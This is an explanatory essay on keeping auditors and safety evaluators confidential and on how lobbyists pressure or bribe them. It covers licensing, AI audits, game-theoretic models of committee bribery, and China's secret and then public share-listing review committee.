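# Confidentiality of auditors and lobbying pressure on safety evaluators

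## What is kept secret about an evaluator, and from whom?

An evaluator is any person or organisation that judges, against a standard, whether a product, a company or, increasingly, an AI system is safe or sound enough for other people to rely on. Examples include auditors, reviewers at drug agencies and firms that test electrical equipment. A company can lose a product because of an unfavourable verdict, so it has reason to influence the evaluators. One old defence is to keep something about the evaluators secret. But "confidential" can mean that outsiders don't know the evaluators' names, that the names are public but individual votes are not, or that names and votes are public but the report is not. Each arrangement guards against a different danger, and some protect the company more than the evaluator.

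### Licences and audits

In public licensing, a company (the applicant) must get a state body's approval before it may act. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. A builder who wants to fill in a wetland may need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Federal law also counts certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as licences.

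Permits range from general to specific. An agency that issues a general permit approves a whole category of activity in advance and looks closely at few individual cases, so anyone who wants to influence the outcome has to try to influence the rule. For a specific permit, officials write terms to fit one applicant's facts. The outcome then depends on what a few people think of one company, so anyone who wants to influence it may be tempted to find out who those people are.

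Some AI products already need permission of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. It authorised most of them through a process for moderate-risk products, in which it decides whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. Experts can disagree in good faith about what counts as equivalent, which leaves room for persuasion.

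A third-party audit is a check of a company's claims or practices by an organisation that is neither the company itself (the auditee) nor its customer. ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) explains that in American regulatory programmes, the company generally hires and pays the assessor, while the agency supervises. The organic label on a supermarket vegetable depends on this kind of assessment.

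In AI, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 to check their compliance with the act's safety rules. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for broader audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, with auditors getting deep access to non-public information and examining the whole organisation as well as its models.

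Sources use the term "third-party" differently. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use it only for researchers who examine a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and call a hired auditor "external". ACUS and the Illinois legislature use "third party" for the hired auditor, which is the more common usage in regulation.

A licensing agency chooses its own reviewers and can withhold their identities from the applicant. In an audit, the company being audited chooses the auditor, signs the contract and lets the audit team into the building, so the auditor's identity can be kept secret only from outsiders.

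### Four things to hide

*Identity confidentiality* means keeping secret who the evaluators are. A licensing body that wants to hide their identities from applicants must also hide them from the public, since applicants can read anything public. Fellow evaluators usually know each other's identities because they sit in the same room. The secrecy may be permanent or end with a change of policy. China, for example, first hid and later published the names of the people who reviewed companies' share listings.

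*Assignment confidentiality* is a milder arrangement, in which the agency publishes the pool of evaluators but keeps secret who handles which case. ACUS's *Peer Review in the Award of Discretionary Grants* (1993) recommends it for the expert panels that rank applications for public research and arts money. Applicants and the public should be able to learn the name of every panel member, but the agency may withhold anything that would reveal to an applicant who reviewed a particular application in detail. ACUS also wants applicants to be able to submit a short confidential list of reviewers they object to, with reasons, which would be hard to do without knowing who is in the pool.

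*Vote confidentiality* means naming the evaluators while keeping secret what each one said or how each one voted. ACUS recommends that applicants be able to request the written evaluations of their proposals, with anything that would link an opinion to its author removed. The other panel members do know who wrote each evaluation, because ACUS also recommends a meeting at which reviewers comment on one another's evaluations. Every panel member must therefore keep the secret. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, requires reviewers to sign a certification promising confidentiality, under penalty of perjury, before they see any application. A committee that votes by secret ballot also hides each member's vote from the other members.

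*Findings confidentiality* covers the content of the evaluation. The company under examination normally sees the findings, and ACUS wants grant applicants to receive the reasons early enough to respond before the final decision. The findings are kept from competitors and the public, and occasionally from the state. Under the Illinois act, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and also sends the redacted copy to the state. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

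How long a secret has to last depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. To stop an applicant from approaching a reviewer beforehand, the agency needs to hide the reviewer's name only until the decision, but retaliation can come years later. Under *delayed disclosure*, an agency keeps names, contacts or findings secret until a fixed time or event and then publishes them. If names will be published, a reviewer has to consider during the review what the company might do afterwards.

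An agency or company can combine the four choices in many ways. The table sets out some combinations by what an outsider can learn.

| Arrangement | Who the evaluators are | Who handles the case | Who held which opinion | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant panel with assignment confidentiality | Public | Secret | Secret | Reasons go to the applicant |
| Named committee with a secret ballot | Public | Public | Secret, even within the committee | Public |
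| Anonymous restaurant inspector | Secret | Secret | Secret | Public |
| AI audit under the Illinois act | Public | Public | Lead auditor signs the result | Public in part |
| Private audit for a company's board | Can be public | Can be public | Known to the board | Secret |

An evaluator's identity, assignments, votes and findings can usually be kept secret or disclosed independently of one another. For example, a restaurant inspector hides their identity from the restaurant but publishes the verdict, while a private auditor is known to the company and publishes nothing. Some disclosures, however, reveal other information. An agency that names the person handling a case also reveals that this person belongs to its pool of evaluators, so it cannot publish assignments and keep identities secret. Similarly, when a committee announces a unanimous result, everyone knows how each member voted,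 even if the rules make votes secret.

Governments can also hide the standard that evaluators apply, which people sometimes confuse with hiding the evaluators. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new AI models for up to thirty days before release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 only after nineteen days. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, developers now face suspension "under criteria the public has never seen". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that under older export rules, the government published the thresholds that triggered a review and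 classified only the assessment methods, so a government can keep part of its procedure secret without leaving companies to guess whether it applies to them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished in October.

Sources disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. The executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an advocacy piece, argues that companies now need approval in practice and that the administration is acting without explicit authority from Congress. If it is right about the lack of authority, the arrangement falls outside ACUS's definition of a permit, which starts from a statutory prohibition. The distinction may matter little to companies that have seen a competitor lose its main product for nineteen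 days.

### Which kinds of pressure need a name

Pressure is any attempt to change an evaluator's judgement other than by evidence. Lobbying is contact by an interested party meant to influence a decision. It may be lawful, and a lobbyist who brings a good new study is offering evidence, which evaluators are supposed to respond to. Bribery is the unlawful extreme. In its advice on grants, ACUS says that political pressure and "ex parte lobbying", meaning contact by one side outside the regular procedure, can bias a decision. It concedes that nobody can measure how often such bias occurs. It would let applicants talk informally with agency staff to exchange general information, but would discourage anyone from privately contacting reviewers or decision makers to influence a particular award.

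A company can bribe a reviewer, threaten one, or quietly offer one a well-paid job only if it knows who the reviewer is, so hiding identities or assignments makes all three harder. An agency can instead publish the names and forbid contact. NIH publishes the rosters of its review panels with a warning that applicants must not communicate with panel members about an application before or after the review. An applicant who ignores the warning risks losing its place in that round, and NIH may seek to have an offender suspended or barred from government awards. A ban of this kind restrains only people who obey it or who fear that someone will report them.

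A company can also put pressure on an evaluator's organisation without knowing the name of anyone who works there. It can tell an audit firm that it will take its business elsewhere next year. Often it doesn't need to say so because, as Farley and Lansang observe, an auditor that hopes for repeat work has a motive to publish narrow and positive findings. Commenters similarly warned the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, that an auditor can satisfy every formal test of independence and still be "captured" by those who pay. Hiding the names of individual staff would not reduce this pressure, because the client applies it to the firm, whose managers know who is on the job.

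Control over access works in much the same way. Organisations such as METR can test unreleased AI models only if the developer lets them in, and Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Uninvited researchers have a little more freedom, but a company can still shut them out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political misinformation in its advertising system, saying they had broken its terms of service. Facebook had to identify those accounts first, whereas a company can shut out an auditor it hired just by ceasing to cooperate.

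An applicant can also complain to the head of the agency or to a friendly legislator. The complaint only needs to identify the case, because the evaluator's superior will find out who reviewed it.

A company needs a reviewer's name to offer that reviewer a job, but a whole profession can grow lenient without any offers because its members expect to work for industry one day. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Neither measure depends on keeping names secret.

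### Protecting the evaluator and protecting the company

Confidentiality serves two reasonable but largely unrelated purposes. NIH says it is essential in review both so that reviewers can exchange opinions candidly and so that trade secrets and commercial information stay protected. It therefore protects reviewers from applicants, among others, and applicants from everyone else.

These two kinds of secrecy differ in whether the company knows the secret. When an agency hides the author of a critical review, it wants to keep the name from the company. When an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement before reading a developer's security plans, the secret belongs to the company, which is free to publish it. A company that objects to publication "to protect the integrity of the audit" may therefore be asking for secrecy that doesn't help the auditor.

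The Illinois act gives the company a good deal of protection but does not protect the auditors' anonymity. A developer may make the auditors read documents on its premises, restrict their note-taking and bind them to confidentiality in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It may redact the published report on similar grounds, though it must describe and justify what it removes. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it.

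ACUS reached a similar conclusion in 2012. It advised agencies to tell the public who the third-party assessors are, and warned that the technical standards agencies adopt may contain confidentiality clauses covering whatever an assessor collects. If an agency adopts such a standard without reading the clauses, the public could learn less about a company's compliance than if the agency had done the inspection itself. ACUS recommended adding reporting rules so that the public gets at least comparable information.

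Secrecy that protects the company can also make an evaluator easier to pressure. The NTIA notes that nondisclosure agreements limit what outside testers can share with the public. If the client presses them to soften a conclusion, they cannot easily show anyone the original. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of what auditors see must stay private, and propose that unredacted reports go to the company's board and executives and in some cases to a regulator. The regulator could then compare the full report with the version the company publishes.

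## How could secrecy stop a lobbyist from buying a decision?

A lobbyist who wants to buy an approval has to find someone who can deliver it, and then find out whether that person did. No court enforces a bribe, so the lobbyist has to trust the evaluator to vote as promised, and the evaluator has to trust the lobbyist to pay.

Hiding identities or assignments makes evaluators hard for a lobbyist to find, and hiding votes makes it hard to see what they did. Both kinds of secrecy also make it harder for the lobbyist to trust someone selling a vote. A committee member whose vote is secret can take the money and still vote against the product, so a lobbyist would be foolish to pay in advance. When assignments are secret, someone who isn't on the case can pretend to be and sell a vote they don't have.

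Keeping the findings confidential prevents none of this. The lobbyist can still find the reviewer and can tell from the approval that the bribe worked. Secret findings may even help the lobbyist, because outsiders can't see that a favourable verdict was given despite a damning report. If an agency publishes its members' votes after two years, a lobbyist can promise to pay then, so for a patient lobbyist delayed disclosure is almost the same as an open vote.

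### How five people can cost less than one

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a committee can cost less than bribing a single official. The paper's example is three neighbours who jointly own a green space that a developer wants to build on, but the same reasoning applies to a safety committee.

Suppose five reviewers vote on a product, and approval takes three votes. The product is bad, all five know it, and each would consider its approval as bad as losing 10 units of money. They care about the outcome and about money, but not about how they vote. If one reviewer decided alone, the lobbyist would have to offer slightly more than 10 units. Buying three votes at that price would cost slightly more than 30.

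The lobbyist instead privately offers each of the five members 1 for a vote to approve, or 11 if that vote turns out to be decisive. An approving vote is decisive, or "pivotal", when exactly three members approve, because any one of them could then have stopped the product by voting against it.

| How many of the other four approve | If this member rejects | If this member approves |
|---|---|---|
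| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Approving leaves a member 1 better off than rejecting in every row, so members don't need to guess how the others will vote, and all five approve. Only three votes are needed, so nobody's vote is decisive, and the lobbyist keeps every promise by paying each member 1. The lobbyist pays 5 in total for a decision that costs the members 50 between them. Even a cent each would be enough, which is why Dal Bó describes the capture of the committee as costless.

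The trick works because every member suffers from the committee's decision but controls only one vote. Even if all five agree beforehand to reject the product, each still does better by breaking the agreement, unless the members can penalize anyone who breaks it.

The lobbyist doesn't need to make the offer to all five, either. Making it to four produces a 4–1 vote, where again nobody is decisive and the split looks like honest disagreement. Dal Bó points out that the same scheme can produce a fairly narrow majority, a large one or unanimity, so an investigator can't learn much from the voting pattern alone.

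Dal Bó offers this model as one possible explanation for the old puzzle of why interest groups seem to get very large favours for very little money. He cites American data in which the benefits averaged about 10,000 times the spending. The data fit the model but don't test it, since influence could be cheap for other reasons.

The scheme also depends on the members believing a promise that the lobbyist hopes never to keep, which is to pay them 33 if exactly three approve. Dal Bó's main model assumes that they believe it, perhaps because a large company deals with many committees over the years and wants a reputation for paying. *Bribing Voters*, the earlier Oxford version of the paper (Dal Bó 2000), relaxes this assumption for a committee of three. Members ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the lobbyist stands to gain, and everyone knows what everyone else was offered. The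 lobbyist can still win approval for almost nothing as long as its gain exceeds the combined losses of some two members. A lobbyist who could afford to buy a majority can therefore avoid paying for one. The lobbyist also benefits from looking rich and eager, whereas buyers usually try to look the opposite.

A committee that must be unanimous is much harder to buy, because every approving vote is decisive. The lobbyist has to make the large payment to all five members, and the price rises above 50. Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity by secret vote after they hear the offers. The price is then about 10 if all five must agree to the switch and about 50 if any one of them can force it. But a member who can force unanimity can also veto any product, including a good one.

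### What a secret ballot does to the offer

Now suppose that the lobbyist learns only whether the committee approved the product. It can no longer pay for decisive votes, because it doesn't know who voted to approve, let alone whose vote was decisive. The best it can do is promise members money if the product is approved. A member who would lose 10 from the approval must be promised more than 10 to favor it, and the lobbyist needs three such members, so the price rises from 5 (or nearly nothing) to just over 30.

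That is a large increase, but it stops only some lobbyists. A company with 20 to gain gives up, while one with 35 to gain still buys the decision, even though the five members lose 50 between them. As Dal Bó notes, secret voting hurts only a lobbyist sophisticated enough to make payments depend on how the other members vote. A lobbyist who would have bought three votes outright at 10 each, even in an open committee, is no worse off.

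What the committee announces also matters. Many committees that vote in secret still publish the count, and a count of 5–0 reveals every vote. Suppose the lobbyist promises 1 to each member if the result is unanimous approval and nothing otherwise. A member who expects the other four to approve can't stop the product, and might as well approve it and take the 1. If everyone thinks this way, the lobbyist again pays 5. But the offer works only if everyone does, because a member who expects the others to refuse has no reason to approve.

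Dal Bó shows that the lobbyist can't remove that weakness in a committee of three. In larger committees it can in theory, by making a more complicated set of promises tied to the vote count. Unanimous approval is then the only stable result, as long as members don't choose at random. But every member would have to know all the promises, and a briber would rather not circulate them. An agency can avoid the problem by announcing the verdict without the count. Even then, if the rules require unanimity, an approval reveals that every member voted for it.

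A secret ballot also fails to stop a lobbyist who can find out how members voted. Dal Bó notes in a footnote that if the lobbyist has a spy in the room, open voting is strictly better, because the public then at least sees what the lobbyist sees.

That footnote points to the main drawback of a secret ballot: it hides votes from people who might punish a bad one. To account for these people, Dal Bó adds a further loss, *R*, that a member suffers for approving a bad product in public, such as not getting reappointed. With open votes, the lobbyist can either compensate three members in full, for 3 × (10 + *R*), or make the pivotal offer to all five and cover only the loss of reappointment, for 5 × *R*. With secret votes, the public can't tell who approved, and Dal Bó assumes that it replaces the whole committee after a bad decision. Every member then stands to lose 10 + *R* from the approval,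 and the lobbyist has to compensate three of them.

If *R* is 2, buying the decision costs the lobbyist 10 under open voting and 36 under secret voting. If *R* is 20, it costs 90 under either system. When *R* is above 15, secrecy no longer makes bribery more expensive, and open voting has the advantage that the public can dismiss the members who voted badly and keep the others.

The number 15 depends heavily on the assumption that the public sacks the whole committee. The public often reacts less strongly to a decision by an anonymous majority. If it leaves the whole committee in place, a secret vote costs the lobbyist only 30, and open voting protects better once *R* exceeds 6.

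Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure on individual members is "strong and well advised". Pressure is well advised when those who reward and punish the members can recognise a good vote. He gives the example of central banks. In 2004 the European Central Bank, whose board members came from different countries, kept votes secret, while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve published them. A governor who has to please people at home may vote better in secret. For a safety committee, the choice depends on whether outsiders can recognise a mistaken approval soon enough to hold it against the members who voted for it.

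### Why more members may help only behind closed doors

The members of Dal Bó's committee all know that the product is bad, but real evaluators usually don't have that certainty. The usual reason for having a committee is that several people with incomplete evidence are more likely to be right together than one alone. In *Committees and special interests*, Grüner and Felgenhauer (2003) ask whether that still holds when a lobbyist interferes. Each member of their committee has private, imperfect information about which decision is right and wants the committee to make it. Interest groups try to sway the votes, and they can see how each member voted only if the committee is open.

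A dishonest vote harms the committee member who casts it only if it changes the decision. In an open committee, the lobbyist sees each vote and can reward a dishonest one however the others voted. As the committee grows, a single vote becomes less likely to change the decision, so the expected harm shrinks while the reward stays the same, and each member becomes cheaper to bribe. In a closed committee, the lobbyist can reward only the outcome, so a dishonest vote that changes nothing brings the member neither harm nor money. The chance of changing the decision then affects the expected harm and the expected reward equally, so it no longer influences the member's choice.

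As a rough example, suppose a committee member has bad news about a product and would find a wrong approval as bad as losing 10 units of money. Suppose also that the member expects each of the others to vote at random, with even odds. In a committee of three, the member's vote is decisive half the time, so a lobbyist can buy it for 5 if votes are public. With five members, the vote is decisive 37.5% of the time and the price falls to 3.75. With nine, the price is about 2.7. If votes are secret, each one costs 10 whatever the committee's size, so a majority costs 20 in a committee of three, 30 in a committee of five and 50 in a committee of nine. The assumption of random voting makes public votes look more expensive to buy than they may be. If members expect bribed colleagues to vote together, hardly any vote is decisive and the price of a public vote drops towards zero, as in Dal Bó's example.

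Grüner and Felgenhauer claim this result only for some cases. The journal version, *Committees and Special Interests* (Felgenhauer and Grüner, 2008), adds two complications. When only one side lobbies, better-informed members don't always produce better decisions. When two opposed groups lobby, their efforts don't cancel out, so an agency can't rely on a company's rivals to keep its reviewers honest.

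A companion paper, *Safety Nets against Corruption* (Felgenhauer and Grüner, 2008), calculates the bribe a lobbyist would have to pay under different arrangements of two reviewers. It assumes that a product is equally likely to be good or bad, that a right decision is worth 1, and that each reviewer's evidence is correct with probability *p*. A reviewer who decides alone and has evidence that the product is bad gives up 2*p* − 1 by approving it, which is the chance that the evidence is right minus the chance that it is wrong. If *p* is 80%, the bribe must be at least 0.6. A reviewer with no evidence gives up nothing by approving the product, so the lobbyist doesn't have to pay anything.

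If two reviewers must both approve, the lobbyist has to pay each of them 0.6, or 1.2 in all. If either reviewer can approve alone, it has to bribe only one, for about 0.88. This bribe is larger than 0.6 because it matters only when both reviewers have bad news, and two pieces of bad news are harder to ignore. But requiring both to approve also means rejecting more good products, since two honest reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will both pass a good product only 64% of the time. Felgenhauer and Grüner conclude that an institution should accept this kind of loss when the stakes are high enough to attract bribery, and avoid it when they are low.

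All of these prices are for a lobbyist who sees only the final decision. Felgenhauer and Grüner say that a lobbyist who could see each reviewer's decision could make more kinds of offer and would do better, which gives the institution a reason to keep individual decisions secret.

### What a hidden panel is worth

So far the lobbyist has known whom to approach. Now suppose an agency draws nine reviewers at random from a pool of 80 for each application, and approval requires six votes. These numbers come from the Chinese committee that reviewed share listings. The product is bad enough that every reviewer will vote against it unless the lobbyist has paid them.

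A lobbyist who knows the nine people on the panel can succeed by bribing six of them, but one who has only the list of 80 has to guess. There are about 232 billion possible panels, and the chance of success is the share of them that contain at least six bribed people. Bribing six people at random has about one chance in 3.6 million of working. The chance rises to 24% with 40 bribes, which is half the pool, to 74% with 56, and to 93% with 64.

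If each bribe costs $10,000, hiding the panel raises the total cost from $60,000 for six people to $640,000 for 64. It also makes discovery far more likely, which would probably matter more to many companies than the money. If each person the lobbyist approaches has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 11% with six approaches and about 73% with 64.

But someone in the agency has to know the nine names to send out the files and book the room. That list is worth up to $580,000 to a lobbyist who was prepared to pay for all 64 bribes. A lobbyist who values the approval at only $400,000 wouldn't try to bribe a hidden panel if it had to pay in advance. With the list, it would need only six bribes and could pay up to $340,000 for the names. So secrecy deters this lobbyist but also gives insiders something to sell, and the better the secrecy works, the more a leaked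 list is worth. Each of the nine members could also sell the list, along with their own vote. An agency that hides its panels has to protect the clerk who knows the names about as carefully as it protects the reviewers.

Hiding assignments also works less well against anyone who comes back often. A law firm or bank that handles 20 applications a year could stay on friendly terms with all 64 reviewers. If a year of this costs as much per reviewer as a single bribe, the total is just over three bribes per application, about half of what a lobbyist with a leaked list would need. Keeping the pool's membership secret would make this harder.

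Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, model an agency that picks a committee from a pool of equally qualified experts. Any one of them could judge the product perfectly alone, so the agency appoints more than one only to make bribery too expensive. The committee must be unanimous, so a lobbyist who knows the members' names has to bribe all of them, including the least corruptible. If the names are secret, the lobbyist has to spread its money over the pool, and some of it goes to experts who aren't on the committee, since they have no reason to admit that they aren't.

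In one of Name-Correa and Yildirim's numerical examples, an agency that publishes its committee members' names needs five members to deter the lobbyist. If it can hide them in a pool of at least 25 experts, one is enough. In a pool of five to eight, hiding both the committee's size and its members' names is worse than naming everyone, more because of a lack of trust in the agency than because of the pool's size. Each member costs the agency a little, so when nobody can see the committee, the agency is tempted to save money by appointing fewer people. The lobbyist expects this and bribes accordingly. Name-Correa and Yildirim propose announcing how many members there are but not who they are. In a pool of ten, an anonymous committee of three then deters the lobbyist as effectively as a named committee of five. This works only if the agency can convince people that the announced number is true.

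The case for hiding the names gets stronger when the lobbyist can make threats. A lobbyist that gets its way has to pay the bribes it promised but doesn't have to carry out its threats, so a successful threat costs it nothing. In the same example, a named committee needs eight members instead of five if the lobbyist can threaten harm worth as much as its own stake.

Sports officials have tried something similar. Name-Correa and Yildirim describe Olympic boxing and figure skating events in which a computer counted only a random, undisclosed selection of the judges' marks, so a briber couldn't know whose marks would count. Organisers still removed several boxing referees and judges at the 2016 Games after suspicious results.

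### What hidden evaluators stop caring about

Keeping an evaluator's name or vote secret protects the evaluator from lobbyists, but it also removes blame for a careless decision and credit for a good one. In Dal Bó's model, public scrutiny makes a bad vote more expensive to buy and lets the public dismiss whoever cast it. It doesn't affect how carefully members judge, because they all know from the start that the product is bad. In practice, people also work harder, or differently, when their reputation depends on the result.

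*Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007) studies committee members who want to advance their careers, and leaves out lobbyists. When votes are secret, outsiders judge each member by the group's decision. Levy finds that members then vote in line with the procedure's existing bias. If a reform needs a large majority to pass, they vote against it more often than they would in public. On a safety committee that needs six votes of nine to approve a product, the same tendency would lead to more rejections, which would protect the public from bad products but also deprive it of some good ones. Levy also finds that, with the right voting rule, secret voting can lead to better decisions than open voting.

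Secrecy can also affect how hard committee members work. In Gersbach and Hahn's model, from *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, members choose how much effort to put into finding out the facts. They work harder when the public can see individual performance, and the committee is more likely to be right. Whoever appoints the members usually benefits later too, because it is easier to see who is good at the job. The exception is when the weaker members catch up with the stronger ones and can no longer be told apart by their performance.

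Gersbach and Hahn also find that members are generally worse off under transparency. An agency therefore can't tell from a request for anonymity whether a reviewer is afraid of lobbyists or just prefers not to have their work compared with their colleagues'.

Concern for reputation can also distort votes. A companion article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (Levy, 2007), describes how members may hide their private views and vote with popular sentiment once the public is watching. The committee then loses the information it was supposed to collect. This seems most likely for a product that people already love or fear.

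Which effect is larger depends partly on who sits on the committee. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, by Mattozzi and Nakaguma, models members who differ in competence and bias and who can abstain. Public voting restrains the biases of competent members, and secret voting restrains those of incompetent ones. Public voting gives better decisions when biases are large, and secret voting does when they are small. Behaviour in their laboratory experiment was consistent with this. A reviewer who hopes for a job in the industry arguably has a large bias, which a secret ballot does not remove.

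These reputation models cover laziness but not bribery, and the bribery models do the reverse, so neither group can settle how much secrecy a safety evaluator should have. A lobbyist may attempt a bribe in one case out of a hundred, but reviewers can be careless in any of them. If secrecy blocked that one bribe but led reviewers to make three extra mistakes, it would do more harm than good, unless the bribed approval was much more harmful than the mistakes. Secrecy looks better where a single approval is worth a lot of money and outsiders can't judge the work anyway, and worse where attempts at bribery are rare and other experts can check the reasoning.

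Some arrangements avoid part of the choice. Name-Correa and Yildirim consider members who must justify an approval, for instance in a written report. A bad product is harder to defend convincingly. If a member minds defending a bad approval three times as much as they mind the harm it does, the named committee in the earlier example can shrink from five members to three. An agency could ask for such reports without revealing who wrote them, though a superior or another expert would have to read them closely enough to notice a bad argument.

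Open meetings also don't guarantee that the public sees the real discussion. *Is Transparency to no avail?* uses a model and case studies to argue that members under pressure to be transparent settle matters beforehand in private meetings. The public then watches a vote that the members have already agreed on, while a lobbyist with a friend on the committee may know what they said in private.

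## What happened when China hid and then published its share-listing reviewers?

From 1999 to 2003, a Chinese committee of about 80 people, whose names were secret, decided which companies could sell shares to the public. In December 2003 the government cut the committee to 25 members and published their names. This is about the closest available thing to a natural experiment on hidden evaluators, although the government changed several other rules at the same time.

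The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which supervises the country's stock markets, set up the committee because a new securities law required one. A company needed the committee's approval to hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Cohn and Miao write in *The Dragon and the Eagle* that companies had to meet some minimum requirements, such as three profitable years in a row, but that the committee had no clear standards beyond these. A rejected company could not challenge the decision in court.

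Companies had good reason to want a favourable vote. According to FinanceAsia's *China's CSRC reforms listing committee*, published shortly before the reform, listed companies rarely paid dividends, so money from shareholders seemed free. Banks also lent to them more readily.

### How the CSRC hid its panels

For each application, the CSRC drew a panel of about nine members at random, and approval required six votes. The CSRC forbade panel members to speak to the company. They learned which company they were judging only when they arrived at the CSRC's building.

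The CSRC had tried weaker safeguards first. It originally chose panel members for their knowledge of the applicant's industry, which made them easy to guess. It also used to send out the files several days ahead, which gave outsiders a way to trace the members.

Both improvements caused problems. A random panel might contain nobody who understood the applicant's business, and the chairman of one health-products company complained to FinanceAsia that the committee couldn't realistically judge every field. Members also had little time to read applications. China Daily's *Members of listing panel named* (2003) reported that, according to investment bankers, some members read an application in the morning and voted on it that afternoon. The newspaper blamed the members' other jobs, but members who first see a file on arrival can't read it beforehand. The CSRC had each application reviewed twice,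 sometimes with sharply different conclusions.

Companies got round the safeguards through "public relations" firms, which officially did not exist. According to rumours that FinanceAsia repeats, these firms found out who was on the panel and then arranged large cash payments, and they needed to reach only two thirds of the members. One banker told journalists that the CSRC had changed a panel on the day of the hearing, and that the new names got out a few hours later. If the story is true, someone inside must have leaked them, since 80 people can form billions of different panels of nine.

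This evidence is thin because it comes from rumours and an unnamed banker. But China Daily, a state-run newspaper with little reason to embarrass the CSRC, also reported that company officials had often tried to contact the secret members illegally, and that financially unstable firms had listed as a result. The secrecy seems to have kept the members' identities from the public more effectively than from the applicants.

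Committee-approved companies that listed from 2002 onwards earned about 0.119 yuan per share in the first half of 2003, less than the 0.146 yuan for a sample of 541 listed companies. This is weak evidence of bribery, since earnings per share depend on how many shares a company has issued, and honest reviewers also make mistakes.

### The official who sold the names

In November 2004 the press reported the arrest of Wang Xiaoshi, a CSRC official who worked closely with the committee. He was accused of taking bribes to tell companies about the committee's members, according to China Daily's *Securities watchdog should also be watched* (2004). He had been a deputy chief of the department that handled public offerings (Han, 2017, *Former Exchange Official Fined $72 Million for Stock Trading Violations*).

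According to FinanceAsia's *China's securities regulator convenes top level meeting*, the buyer was a textile company and the sale took place the previous year, when the names were still secret. Investigators also suspected Wang of taking a bribe from a company that wanted to issue a convertible bond, a loan that investors can exchange for shares. In 2005 a court sentenced him to thirteen years in prison.

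The CSRC gave up secrecy before the public knew that one of its own officials had been selling the list of members. China Daily reported the publication of the names on 27 December 2003, more than ten months before the news of Wang's arrest. Some accounts suggest instead that the scandal led to the reform. Cohn and Miao, for example, write that the membership became public after 2005.

Wang could profit from the committee without having a vote on it because he had access to the list of members. Publishing the names at least ended the sale of that list, since anyone could then read it online for free. It is much harder to tell whether publication also reduced bribery.

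### What changed in December 2003

The CSRC issued its new rules on 5 December 2003 and published them six days later. The table compares them with the old arrangements, using China Daily's *New rule to improve listing approval* (2003) and a China Law & Practice legal summary, *China Securities Regulatory Commission, Share Issuance Examination Committee Tentative Procedures* (2003).

| | Before | After |
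|---|---|---|
| Members | 80, all part-time | 25, of whom 13 full-time |
| Length of a term | Two years | One year, up to three in a row |
| Members' names | Secret | Public |
| Date and attendance of each meeting | Secret | Public |
| Votes needed for approval | Six of nine | Five of seven |
| Reviews of each application | Two | One |

Five of the 25 members came from the CSRC and 20 from outside, including accountants, lawyers and fund managers. One was the head of Chinese share trading at the Swiss bank UBS. Another, a fund manager who asked not to be named, told a reporter that publicity would keep members honest: "As everything is now exposed to the public, how could you do something wrong?"

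The reform ended the secrecy of members' identities and assignments but kept their individual votes confidential from the public. The rules introduced open ballots, banned abstentions and made members write down their opinions, and China Daily reported that members would have to reveal how they voted. But according to Cohn and Miao, the CSRC kept the record of individual votes to itself. A member's superiors could check how the member had voted, and so could a lobbyist who knew someone with access to the record.

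Because so many things changed at once, nobody can credit any later improvement to the published names alone. Some of the changes also worked against each other. A lobbyist needed five votes instead of six, which made approval easier to secure, but shorter terms gave lobbyists less reason to cultivate members. Full-time members had more time to read the files, but they also handled more cases and became more familiar to the banks and law firms that kept coming back.

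The applications changed too, since from February 2004 each company had to hire a sponsor, a securities firm that vouched for it and could lose its right to sponsor others if the firm was at fault for a fraud. The CSRC also stopped reviewing IPOs from August 2004 to January 2005 and from May 2005 to June 2006, about 17 of the first 30 months under the new rules. Even a careful count of bribes in those years would therefore partly reflect how few companies were applying.

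### What companies bought once the names were public

Lobbying firms kept operating after the reform. In 2006 a chemicals company, Qingdao Kingking, hired one owned by the brother of a former CSRC vice chairman to help with its IPO. A court later found that the firm had paid Xiao Shiqing, a former senior CSRC official, 200,000 yuan in cash for using his influence to get the IPO approved. Xiao received a suspended death sentence for this and much larger offences, according to SHINE's *Ex boss of Galaxy gets death for insider trading, bribes*.

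ChinaFile's *Finding IPO Alley*, an early 2013 investigation by the Chinese news organisation Caixin, gives the fullest account of how the business worked in later years. By then the committee had sixty members, seven of whom sat on each case. Five days before a hearing, the CSRC posted the names of the company and the reviewers on its website.

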